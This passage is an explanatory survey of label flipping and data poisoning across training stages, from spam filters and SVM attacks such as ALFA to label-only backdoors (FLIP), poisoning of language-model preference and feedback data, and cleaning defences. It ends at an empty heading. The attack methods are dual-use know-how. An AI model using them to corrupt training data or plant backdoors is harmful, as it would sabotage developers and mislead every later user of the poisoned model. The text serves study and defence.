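# Label flipping and data poisoning across the stages of model training

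## The stages of training and what an attacker can change at each

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. A developer trains a model by showing it many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs fit those examples. An attacker who can alter some of the examples can therefore change the model without touching its code. In the simplest version, label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, which are the answers attached to the examples. The oldest poisoning attack in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

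Spam filtering is still the plainest case. An email service trains a filter on messages labeled "spam" or "not spam", and many of those labels come from users who press a button. The filter learns which words, links and senders go with which label. Suppose a spammer opens a few thousand accounts and uses them to report their own advertisements as "not spam". When the service next retrains the filter, it learns to treat the wording of those advertisements as a sign of legitimate mail, and more of the next batch reaches inboxes. Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spam groups regularly tried this on Gmail, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

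An attacker can also poison a spam filter without changing any labels. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an attacker who can only send email, all of which enters the training set labeled as spam. The attacker fills these messages with words that appear in the victim's legitimate email. The labels are correct, since the messages really are spam, but the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts hiding legitimate mail. A company bidding for a contract might use this method to hide a rival's bid from the customer.

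### Poisoning and attacks on a finished model

Both of these attackers change the filter itself. A spammer who misspells "pharmacy" to get past the filter changes only the message, which researchers call evasion. Language models face the same kind of attack when someone writes a prompt that gets the model to ignore its restrictions, or hides instructions in a document that the model will read while answering. Such text acts only while the model handles a request. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that prompts and retrieved documents influence an answer without changing the weights, while training does change them. Because poisoning acts through training, it reaches every later user of the model, including people who never see the attacker's text.

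Hidden instructions in a web page are an attack on the finished model if a chatbot fetches the page to answer a question. The same text may also poison the next training run if a developer's crawler collects the page.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, note that some researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker trains the model and then hands it over sabotaged. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and reserve data poisoning for attacks in which the attacker supplies data to a victim who trains as usual. The difference matters when comparing results, because an attacker who controls the training procedure can do far more than one who only contributes examples.

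### Terms and measures

A label flip changes the label of an existing training example and leaves its input untouched, while data injection adds new examples chosen by the attacker. In a spam filter trained on user reports, someone who marks a stranger's spam as legitimate flips a label, while a spammer who emails an advertisement to their own account and marks it as legitimate injects an example. Nelson and colleagues describe an attacker who also injects examples, but with labels that a human checker would accept, which makes the attack clean-label. Clean-label poisoning is the realistic case when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat database and antivirus tools then label it.

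Attackers also have different goals. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, perhaps until the owner gives up on the system. Targeted poisoning changes the output on chosen inputs, such as one company's bids, without changing the others. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose, such as a patch in the corner of an image or a particular word or writing style. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so routine accuracy tests tend to miss the backdoor.

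The term "label flipping" describes what an attacker changes but doesn't specify the attacker's goal. NIST calls it an effective targeted attack for anyone who controls the labels, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists a method that plants a backdoor by changing labels alone. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) associates label flipping with a general loss of performance and contrasts it with backdoors, which is too narrow.

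Two numbers describe the size of an attack. The poison count is the number of training examples that the attacker controls. The poisoning rate is their share of the whole:

poisoning rate = poisoned training examples ÷ all training examples

The poisoning rate depends on what one counts as an example. In one of Nelson and colleagues' set-ups, the attack emails made up about 2% of the messages but contained more than six times as many words and symbols as all the original mail.

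The attack success rate measures an attack's effect as the share of relevant test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues count a targeted attack on a classifier as successful when the model outputs the attacker's chosen label, and an untargeted one as successful when it outputs any wrong label. For generated text, where success can be a matter of degree, they allow a score between 0 and 1 for each answer (for how insulting it is, for instance) and average the scores. The success rate means little unless it is compared with how often a clean model gives the attacker's preferred output. If a clean model already does so on 5% of the inputs, a success rate of 6% means the attack had little effect.

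### Random label noise and deliberate flips

Training sets contain wrong labels even without an attack. People labeling emails, for example, sometimes misread them or press the wrong button. These mistakes do less harm than you might expect from their number, as long as they are random.

Suppose that among emails of some kind a fraction p deserve the label spam, and that careless users flip each label with probability η, whatever the email contains. The fraction that ends up with the label spam is

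p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), which rearranges to p′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

As long as η is below one half, p′ is on the same side of ½ as p. Noise of 10% shrinks the majority's margin by a fifth but never changes which label is in the majority. With enough data, a filter that follows the majority still learns the same rule, but it needs more examples than it would without the noise.

A deliberate attacker concentrates label errors on a chosen target. Suppose a training set has 10,000 emails, and 50 of them advertise a certain pill and are correctly labelled spam. Flipping 30 of those 50 labels corrupts 0.3% of the training set but labels 60% of the pill emails as legitimate. Random errors at the same overall rate would affect 0.15 of the 50 on average, and would usually miss them all.

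A dataset does not record motive, so only the pattern of the errors can distinguish deliberate label flipping from honest mistakes. But honest mistakes can have a pattern too. Raters who share a misunderstanding or a taste will err in the same direction, and their labels may look much like an attack. This complicates any defence that searches for suspicious labels.

### Three questions about an attacker

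Results from different poisoning studies are comparable only when the studies involve similar attackers. An attacker can mostly be described by what they can change, whether they can choose which examples to change, and what they know about the training.

Zhao and colleagues sort attacks into those that alter labels, those that alter inputs, and those that alter both or make up new examples. What an attacker can change usually depends on their role. A hired rater controls labels but cannot edit the material being labeled. The sender of an email controls its text but, in Nelson and colleagues' scenario, not its label or technical headers.

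The pill example depends entirely on the attacker being free to choose which examples to change. Someone who can browse a dataset and edit any entry can flip the labels that most help the attack. A crowd worker who receives tasks at random has to wait for a useful one, and the author of a web page can choose its subject but cannot alter anyone else's page. Published attacks often assume the attacker can choose freely, for instance by selecting every training example that mentions a given name.

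Attackers differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the settings of the training run. A black-box attacker knows little or none of this, and a gray-box attacker knows some of it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also considers whether the attacker knows in advance which inputs the finished model will face, which earlier work tended to leave unstated. An attacker who knows too little can train a substitute model on similar data, design the poison against that, and hope it also works on the real model. Researchers study white-box attackers mainly because they show the worst case, so a high success rate in such a study is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction. Fendley and colleagues note that even papers restricted to data poisoning often assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

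### From pretraining to user feedback

A modern language model is trained in several stages, and what serves as the label changes from stage to stage, whereas a spam filter learns in one step from one kind of label. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest public record of such a sequence. It covers a language model built at the Allen Institute for AI and released with its training data and code.

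Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token, and the token that actually follows serves as the label. Because the label is part of the text, an attacker has no separate label to flip and instead injects data by publishing text for a crawler to collect. Web pages make up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, and most of the rest comes from academic papers and public code. Models that handle images often pretrain by matching pictures with captions, which act as labels that an attacker could swap.

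Planted text still has to get through the developer's cleaning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces its path from the web page through crawling, extraction and filtering. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. An attacker who posts a thousand identical copies of a page may therefore get only one into the training data. Varied, fluent text is more likely to get through than the overall survival rate implies, because much of what the developers removed was duplicate or junk.

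Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains this text predictor to answer requests. It uses prompts paired with example answers, which serve as the labels. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model and Türkoğlu's standard example, hired labelers wrote the answers. Developers now rely heavily on other models to write them. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, Ettinger and colleagues took prompts from existing collections and generated the reasoning synthetically. An outsider whose prompt enters such a collection controls an input, but a model generates much of the label.

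Label flipping in its original sense is possible again in preference training. Each example is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking which is better. Swapping "better" and "worse" trains the model to prefer the worse answer without changing any of the text. The labels may come from people, such as the roughly 40 labelers used for InstructGPT. They may also come from a judge model, a language model that rates or compares other models' answers, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). Developers use the pairs either to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the raters would, or to adjust the language model directly.

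In the next stage, the language model writes new answers, receives a score for each, and is trained to favour the kinds of answers that scored well. The score is now the label, and it usually comes from another model. This may be a reward model or, as in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a judge model that grades answers to about 117,000 user instructions. An outside contributor cannot write these scores directly and would have to corrupt the data used to train the scorer. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such data, which consists of a prompt, two answers, a preference label, and a sentence or two in which a person explains the choice. For mathematics and code, many developers replace the reward model with a fixed program that checks the answer, a method that *OLMo-Detect*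 (2026) describes as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An attacker would then have to corrupt the reference answers or the tests, because no rater judges the answers.

Training can continue after release if a company collects ratings, reports and conversations from its users and trains the next version on them. The user's reaction is then the label, and since the user also wrote the prompt, one person may control both the input and the label of a training example. Users can try again after each update and see what changed, as the spammers did with Gmail. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was meant to learn language from the people who talked to it, and it picked up offensive statements from them. Cinà and colleagues cite it as a case of poisoning in practice.

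| Stage | What the model trains on | What acts as the label | Who supplies the label | What an outside contributor might change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code | The next token | Authors of the text | Whole documents |
| Instruction tuning | Prompts with example answers | The example answer | Hired writers, volunteers, other models | Prompts, sometimes answers |
| Preference training | Two answers to one prompt | The mark for the better answer | Hired raters, volunteers, judge models | The mark, sometimes the prompt |
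| Training against a reward or judge model | The model's own new answers | The score | A reward model, judge model or checking program | Ratings that taught the scorer, sometimes prompts |
| Updates from user feedback | Conversations and reactions to them | A rating, report or choice | Users | Both the conversation and the reaction |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, which anyone can try to poison by publishing a web page, from later stages, where attacks assume access that ordinary web users lack. But published training recipes show that some later-stage data also comes from the public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces Olmo 3's data mix, in which WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations, accounts for roughly a seventh of the instruction examples (302,406 of about 2.1 million) and a fifth of the preference pairs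 (30,248 of about 150,000). However, Ettinger and colleagues list WildChat as a source of prompts, so its users had more influence over inputs than over labels. Because the collection dates from 2024, an attacker today would have to target a future collection.

The stages also differ greatly in size. Poisoning 150 examples would affect 0.1% of those preference pairs, 0.007% of the instruction examples, and about 0.000004% of the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. In pretraining, however, the number of poisoned documents appears to matter more than their share of the data.

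## Flipping the labels of a classifier

For an attacker who controls only labels, which labels to flip often matters more than how many. Random flips at a rate below one half leave the majority label for each kind of email unchanged, so an email filter with enough data still learns the right rule. A classifier trained on only a hundred examples may not find that majority, so random flips can do noticeable damage.

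### Moving a decision boundary

The nearest-mean classifier is simple enough to work through by hand. It averages the training points in each class and assigns a new point to the class with the closer average. With a single feature, the boundary lies halfway between the two averages. Suppose 50 points in a lower class average −2 and 50 points in an upper class average +2, so the boundary is at 0. An attacker who can flip ten labels could choose which ones to flip in several ways.

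| Labels flipped | Lower average | Upper average | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Five at −2 and five at +2 | −1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Ten at +4, relabeled as lower | −1 | +1.5 | 0.25 |
| Ten at +1, relabeled as lower | −1.5 | +2.25 | 0.375 |

Flipping five labels on each side imitates random errors. The averages move closer together, but their midpoint does not change. If the attacker instead relabels ten upper-class points at +4 as lower-class, the lower class's average becomes (50 × −2 + 10 × 4) ÷ 60 = −1. The upper class keeps 40 points, with an average of (50 × 2 − 10 × 4) ÷ 40 = 1.5. The boundary moves from 0 to 0.25, so the classifier misclassifies upper-class points between those values.

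The boundary moves because all ten flips go in the same direction. Choosing extreme points doesn't help against this classifier. Flipping ten points at +1 moves the boundary further than flipping ten at +4, because it removes some of the upper class's lower members and so raises that class's average.

Flipping the labels of points far from the boundary helps an attacker against a support vector machine (SVM), the classifier in most early work on label flipping. SVM training balances a wide gap between the classes against a penalty for each training point that falls inside the gap or on the wrong side. The penalty is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the classifier's score for the point. A point with label +1 and a score of 3 has no penalty. Flipping its label raises the penalty to 4, which strongly favors moving the boundary. Flipping a point with label +1 and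 a score of 0.2 only raises its penalty from 0.8 to 1.2.

### The attacker's two-level problem

The best flips therefore depend on how the model learns, and what the model learns depends on the flips. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another, which they call a bilevel problem:

choose z to maximise the error of w(z) on correctly labeled examples,

where w(z) is the model that the developer gets by training on the flipped labels,

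and at most m labels are flipped.

Here z lists the labels to flip. The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training, which fits the model to its data as well as possible. The attacker solves the outer problem and must predict the result of that training for every set of flips.

Trying every possible set of label flips is impractical even for small datasets. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) counted over 7 × 10³⁰ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300. They started an exhaustive search and stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation.

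Practical attacks look for a good set of flips rather than the best possible one. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) uses a heuristic to search for the labels whose flipping most raises an SVM's error on a separate validation set. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a greedy search, in which the attacker tries each possible flip, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the most harmful flip, and repeats this with the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 1,810 training runs. That is feasible for a tiny linear classifier, but the number of runs grows quickly with the dataset, and a greedy search can miss flips that are harmful only in combination.

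Xiao and colleagues avoid most of the retraining by changing the objective. Their attacker looks for a set of labels that the original classifier would consider badly wrong but that a newly trained classifier can fit well. If the new classifier fits such labels, it must disagree with the original one, and so it will probably do badly on honest data too. The attack, called ALFA, makes a second copy of every training example with the opposite label. It gives the two copies weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and then alternates between two steps:

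- With the weights fixed, it trains an SVM on the weighted examples, which is a standard quadratic program.
- With the SVM fixed, it shifts weight towards copies that the new SVM fits better than the original one did, which is a linear program.

The weights settle after five to ten rounds, and the attacker then flips the labels of the examples whose opposite-label copies have the most weight. The computation took about three seconds for 300 examples.

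Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with simpler ways of choosing which 20 labels to flip among 100 artificial training points. Flipping the labels of the points nearest the boundary imitates a careless labeler who gets the hard cases wrong, while flipping those of the furthest points imitates a malicious labeler who gets the easy cases wrong. The table gives the error rates on 800 test points for a linear SVM and for one with an RBF kernel, which can draw a curved boundary.

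| Pattern and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight pattern, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved pattern, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved pattern, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

On the straight pattern, random flips hardly changed the linear SVM, while the same number of optimised flips multiplied its error by twelve. But random flips nearly doubled the error of the RBF SVM on the curved pattern. With two features, the attacker can rotate the boundary as well as shift it. ALFA rotated the linear SVM's boundary on the curved pattern by almost 90 degrees.

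Xiao and colleagues also measured how many flips it takes to make an SVM no better than guessing on ten real datasets. With 200 training examples, an attacker had to flip 37% to 47% of the labels at random to do this to a linear SVM, depending on the dataset, or 17% to 44% using ALFA, the optimised attack. RBF SVMs were more fragile, at 7% to 42% for random flips and 2% to 22% for ALFA. Against linear SVMs, however, flipping the furthest points took fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten datasets, and random flipping took slightly fewer than ALFA on one.

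More training data made the RBF SVMs more resistant to label flips. On one dataset, the share of labels that had to be flipped at random rose from 6% with 100 training examples to 23% with 300, while the share for ALFA rose from 3% to 8%. For linear SVMs, ALFA's share stayed roughly constant, so the number of flips grew roughly in proportion to the dataset. Percentages from a few hundred examples are a poor guide to how an RBF SVM trained on a million would fare.

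To help SVMs deal with noisy labels, Biggio and colleagues had proposed a correction to the table of similarities that an SVM computes between its training examples. Xiao and colleagues found that the corrected SVM handled random flips, but its performance still dropped greatly under ALFA.

### A faster attack on tabular data

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, applied the same idea to neural networks trained on tables of measurements. Their attack, Falfa, works on any classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the label in the data. The attacker trains one model on the original labels and another on partly flipped labels. For a given example, let p be the probability that the original model gives to class 1, and p′ the probability that the poisoned model gives. Labeling the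 example as class 1 then adds

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) − log(p′ ÷ (1 − p′))

to a total that the attacker wants to make as small as possible. Class 1 is therefore the useful label wherever the poisoned model already leans towards class 1 more than the original did, and class 0 is the useful label wherever it leans that way less. Because each label contributes separately to the total, a linear program can quickly pick the most useful flips within the budget. The attacker then retrains the poisoned model on the new labels and repeats the process, which converged after two rounds on average.

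Chang and colleagues tested the attack on ten datasets with between 455 and 1,600 training examples. Flipping 10% of the labels at random reduced accuracy by an average of 0.98 percentage points. Falfa reduced it by between 2.3 and 11.6 points, with an average of 7.6, and ALFA reduced it by an average of 7.4. Falfa's main advantage over ALFA was speed. On the slowest dataset, Falfa took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406.

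These losses are much smaller than some reported in 2012, when flipping 10% of the labels with ALFA reduced RBF SVMs to chance accuracy on many datasets. Chang and colleagues used larger training sets and tuned their SVM's settings, which probably explains part of the difference.

They also found that chosen flips are harder to notice than random ones. Random flips lower accuracy on the training data and on clean test data at a similar rate, because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. Chosen flips do form a learnable pattern, so the model's accuracy stays high on the training data while it falls on clean data. A developer who tests the model only on data from the same poisoned source may conclude that the task is easy and the model is good.

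### Cleaning labels with nearest neighbours

One defence looks for labels that disagree with those of similar examples. Paudice and colleagues expected an aggressive attacker to flip the labels of points far from the decision boundary, where nearly all of a point's neighbours still have the correct label. Their defence finds the k training examples closest to each point. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a chosen threshold, the point gets that label.

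They tested the defence against their own greedy attack, using a linear classifier with 100 training examples. The attacker knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, by 6.0 on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and by 4.5 on a spam dataset. With the defence, the error returned to about its original level on the cancer and spam data and was very slightly above it on the digits.

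The defence does slight harm when there is no attack, because it relabels some clean points where the classes overlap. It also needs some trusted data. Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not alter. They set the threshold at one half, which the more common of two labels always reaches, so every training point took the majority label of its neighbours. Higher thresholds left more clean labels unchanged but gave less protection.

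Majority voting fails when most of an example's neighbours have flipped labels. In the spam example, an attacker relabeled 30 of the 50 pill advertisements as legitimate. If these emails resemble each other more than they resemble other mail, about 60% of each one's neighbours carry the wrong label. Cleaning would then tend to change the 20 correct labels to legitimate as well. Paudice and colleagues left for future work both attacks with coordinated flips and attackers who try to avoid detection.

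Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who plan for the cleaning step. By adding 3% poisoned examples, they raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite five cleaning defences, including one that used nearest neighbours. Their attacks place poisoned points close together so that they count as each other's neighbours. If a defence compares each point's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours, every point in a tight group of eleven poisoned points with the same label will match all ten.

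The attacker in Koh and colleagues' work injects new examples and can place them wherever they do the most damage. An attacker who can only flip labels has to work with the points already in the dataset. They could relabel a whole natural cluster, such as all the advertisements for one product, but the data may not contain a cluster in a useful place. Koh and colleagues' results show that this kind of cleaning is unreliable against a prepared attacker, but not how much damage an attacker limited to flipping labels could do.

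An attacker can also flip labels to poison a classifier that is itself a nearest-neighbour vote. *Geometric Algorithms for $k$-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an approximation algorithm for choosing which labels to flip, and the resulting attack is provably within some bound of the best possible one.

Other defences measure how much each training example affects the model and discard the harmful ones. Retraining without each example in turn is slow on large datasets, so some researchers estimate the effect mathematically instead. Theorists have looked for learning algorithms that tolerate a share of maliciously flipped labels, but according to Paudice and colleagues the efficient ones rely on restrictive assumptions about the data. A certificate is a proof that a limited number of flips cannot change a given prediction, even if nobody can find the flipped labels.

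### A backdoor from labels alone

A developer with a few hundred trustworthy test examples can notice a large fall in accuracy, but would probably miss a backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a trigger to some training images and giving those images the label they want the model to output. An attacker who controls only the labels cannot add the trigger, and many researchers assumed that a model trained on clean images was safe from backdoors.

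*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier by changing only training labels, without putting the trigger in any training image. The paper mainly tested this attack, called FLIP, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The goal was to make a model classify trucks as deer whenever the picture contains the trigger.

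The attacker first trains an ordinary backdoored model on a copy of the dataset with extra pictures of trucks that contain the trigger and are labeled "deer". The victim never receives this model. The attacker saves its weights at many points during training to record how a model changes as it learns the backdoor.

The attacker then looks for labels on the clean images that would change a model in the same way. Starting from saved weights θₖ, one training step on a batch that includes the doctored images gives the weights θₖ₊₁. Another step from the same starting point uses clean versions of those images with adjustable labels, and gives φₖ₊₁. These adjustable labels can divide their probability among several classes, for instance 70% truck and 30% deer. The attacker adjusts them to reduce

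‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² ÷ ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two results, scaled by how far the backdoored model moved in that step. If this were zero at every step, training on clean images with the adjusted labels would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. The two-level problem has become a series of single training steps, which are far easier to optimise than a whole training run.

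Finally, the attacker turns the adjusted labels into ordinary ones. For each image, they compare the highest score among the wrong classes with the score of the true class. They flip only the labels with the largest differences.

Jha and colleagues used a faint wave pattern over the whole image as the trigger and reached an attack success rate of 55% by flipping 300 labels, or 0.6% of the dataset. The rate was 87% with 500 flips. With 1,000 flips it was 99.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Relabeling random trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many flips to plant a working backdoor, and so did relabeling the images that most resembled the trigger. This means that FLIP does not simply select images by their visual similarity to the trigger.

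The attack's success rate varied with the trigger and the model. When the trigger changed only three pixels, 1,500 flips gave a success rate of 30%. With the wave pattern and a different network, VGG-19, 1,500 flips gave 70%. The attack also became weaker when the attacker knew only part of the training data. The victim's choice of network had less effect, and labels designed for ResNet-32 still gave 98% success on the related ResNet-18.

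Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the main result. They flipped 1,500 labels, or 3% of CIFAR-10, and trained a ResNet-32 three times. On average, the models classified 99.7% of trucks with the wave pattern as deer, compared with 0.1% for a model trained on clean labels. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. They used the truck labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so this result confirms the effect of those labels more than the method for finding them. However, they ran the method themselves on three other pairs of classes, with success rates between 94% and 99%.

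Dey and Islam had less success with another trigger, a small patch of black and white pixels, which worked on only 32% of images, compared with the 99.9% Jha and colleagues had published. The two figures are not directly comparable because Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues had used all four.

The attack flips 3% of all labels, but the flips are concentrated in one class. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips fell on trucks, about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set. An attacker therefore needs wide access. Crowd workers who label a random tenth of the images would receive about 150 of the 1,500 images to be flipped. They could choose new flips among the images they receive, but in Jha and colleagues' experiments, even the best 150 flips from the whole dataset gave a success rate of 12%.

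An attacker has much wider access when a model supplies the labels. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to copy the outputs of a "teacher" model. Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor in the teacher did not carry over to the student, which responded to the trigger only 0.2% of the time. They then used the adjustable labels from FLIP without rounding them to a single class, as a malicious teacher could. These labels reliably transferred the backdoor and were more effective than ordinary flips.

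It is still unclear why flipped labels on clean images can make a model respond to a pattern it has never seen. Jha and colleagues observed that the flipped labels at first moved the model's weights in much the same direction as correct labels would. After about 200 batches, close to one full pass through the data, the direction changed abruptly to match that of the backdoored model. The model's internal representations of the flipped images also began to merge with those of real deer. This merging makes the flips hard to find by inspecting the poisoned model. Dey and Islam had more success comparing the labels with features from a network that had never been trained on the flipped labels.

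## Flipped labels on top of self-supervised features

A network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. When the network learns entirely from labeled images, a flipped label can distort these features as well as the final decision. Many developers now start instead with an encoder, a network that someone else has already trained without labels to turn images into features. They then use their own labels only to train a small classifier on those features. DINOv2, a widely used encoder, was trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and its large version represents each image with 1,024 numbers.

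If the developer freezes the encoder, an attacker who controls only labels can't change the features, only the boundaries that the classifier draws between classes. Poisoning the encoder through its training images is a different attack. The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the features. With 1,024 features and ten classes, it has about 10,000 weights, which is too few to memorise thousands of wrong labels scattered among 50,000 images. A full network can memorise them easily.

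### Why random flips mostly cancel out

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, gave a mathematical explanation that covers encoders trained by contrastive learning. The developer makes altered copies of each image by cropping, blurring or recoloring it, and the encoder learns to give copies of the same image similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. Two photographs of apples often produce copies that look alike, so the features of apple images end up close together even though nobody labeled them. Xue and colleagues call such a group a subclass. Apples and oranges might be two subclasses of the class "fruit".

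Let F be a table of the features of all n training images, with one row per image. The singular value decomposition splits F into separate patterns across the images, called singular vectors, each with a strength called its singular value. Xue and colleagues assumed that altered copies of images from the same subclass resemble each other and that copies from different subclasses rarely do. Under this assumption, they proved that F has one large singular value for each subclass, that the others are small, and that the correct labels align closely with the strong patterns.

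A linear probe learns strong patterns much more readily than weak ones. Xue and colleagues analysed a probe trained with squared error and a penalty β on large weights. Such a probe reproduces the part of the labels that lies along a pattern with singular value s at

s² ÷ (s² + β)

of its original size. If β is 0.01, the probe keeps 99% of the part along a pattern with s = 1, but only 1% of the part along a pattern with s = 0.01. The correct labels lie mostly along strong patterns, so the probe learns them. Random flips shrink each class's majority, but otherwise they follow no pattern and spread thinly over n directions, nearly all of them weak.

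In the ideal case, where all images in a subclass have identical features, this amounts to a majority vote. The probe must give every apple the same answer, so it gives the label that most apples carry. For K classes and flips to random other classes, Xue and colleagues proved that the probe recovers the correct label of every training image as long as

share of labels flipped < (K − 1) ÷ (K + r − 1),

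minus a term that grows as the subclasses become less compact. Here r is the size of the largest subclass divided by that of the smallest. With ten classes and equal subclasses the limit is 90%. It falls to 50% if all the wrong labels in a subclass name the same wrong class.

Both limits assume the flips are spread randomly across the training set. An attacker who concentrates them on one group, as with the pill advertisements, can still outvote the correct labels there. Good features don't help the defender here, because they place the correctly labeled examples right beside the flipped ones.

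Xue and colleagues also tested contrastive pretraining on a small network, ResNet-32, by fine-tuning all of it after flipping 80% of the labels at random. They combined the pretraining with three training methods designed to resist bad labels or overfitting. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, no pretraining | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, no pretraining | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
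|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crust | 33.8% | 77.9% | 18.5% | 34.8% |
| Mixup | 40.7% | 74.8% | 15.1% | 30.3% |
| ELR | 69.5% | 77.7% | 23.4% | 35.9% |

These were large gains in 2022, but they depended on extreme noise. With 20% of the labels flipped, pretraining added between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points.

### Tests with newer encoders

Newer encoders start from much higher accuracy. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on frozen DINOv2 features, using labels that contained human annotators' real mistakes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 99.4% with clean labels, 98.3% with 17% of labels wrong, and 93.2% with 40% wrong. A loss function designed for noisy labels raised the last figure to 98.3%.

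The probe did much worse with few labels. With 50 images per class, flipping 60% of the labels at random reduced its accuracy from 95.1% to 68.4%. With 100 per class, it fell from 97.0% to 81.2%. Each flip is a larger share of a small dataset, and the probe can also memorise the labels more easily, since a linear classifier with 1,024 features can usually fit any labels on 500 images. The features were still informative, as a weighted vote among nearest neighbours using the same 50 noisy labels per class was right 93.1% of the time.

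Results are also worse when the encoder separates the classes less cleanly. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, used frozen DINOv2 features to classify skin lesions into eight types. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of each type that the classifier gets right. A linear probe scored 62.2% with clean labels, 52.3% with 10% of labels flipped at random, and 40.9% with 40% flipped.

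Unequal class sizes probably explain part of this drop. The dataset has 12,875 images of ordinary moles and 239 of the rarest lesion, a ratio of about 54 to 1. If each type formed one subclass, Xue and colleagues' formula would guarantee correct answers only up to about 11% noise. Flipping 40% of the mole labels evenly across the other seven types would add over 700 mislabeled moles to the rarest class, which has only 239 genuine images.

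The pattern of the errors matters too. On blood-cell images, where the classes are closer in size, a two-layer classifier on DINOv2 features fell from 98.5% to 89.4% with 40% random flips, and to 82.3% when Li and Wang flipped labels only between similar cell types.

An attacker can do better than either pattern by choosing each flip. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, showed how to do this for softmax regression, the standard way to train a linear classifier. Each flip changes the next training step by an amount that depends only on that example's features and its old and new labels. The attacker can therefore score every possible flip separately and take the best ones, without searching over combinations. They proved that this choice is optimal for a single step, and found that it did substantially more damage than the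 same number of random flips. They assumed a strong attacker who sees the model at every step and can choose new flips each time.

A linear probe is a classifier of this kind, with the encoder's features as its inputs. If the encoder is public, an attacker who has the images can compute the exact features the victim will use. Freezing a public encoder thus protects the features from flipped labels but also removes much of the attacker's uncertainty. Accuracy under random label noise is a poor guide to how a probe would perform against such an attacker. Some researchers build certificates on the same kind of features, and these can hold for any choice of flips up to a stated number.

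### Fine-tuning brings memorisation back

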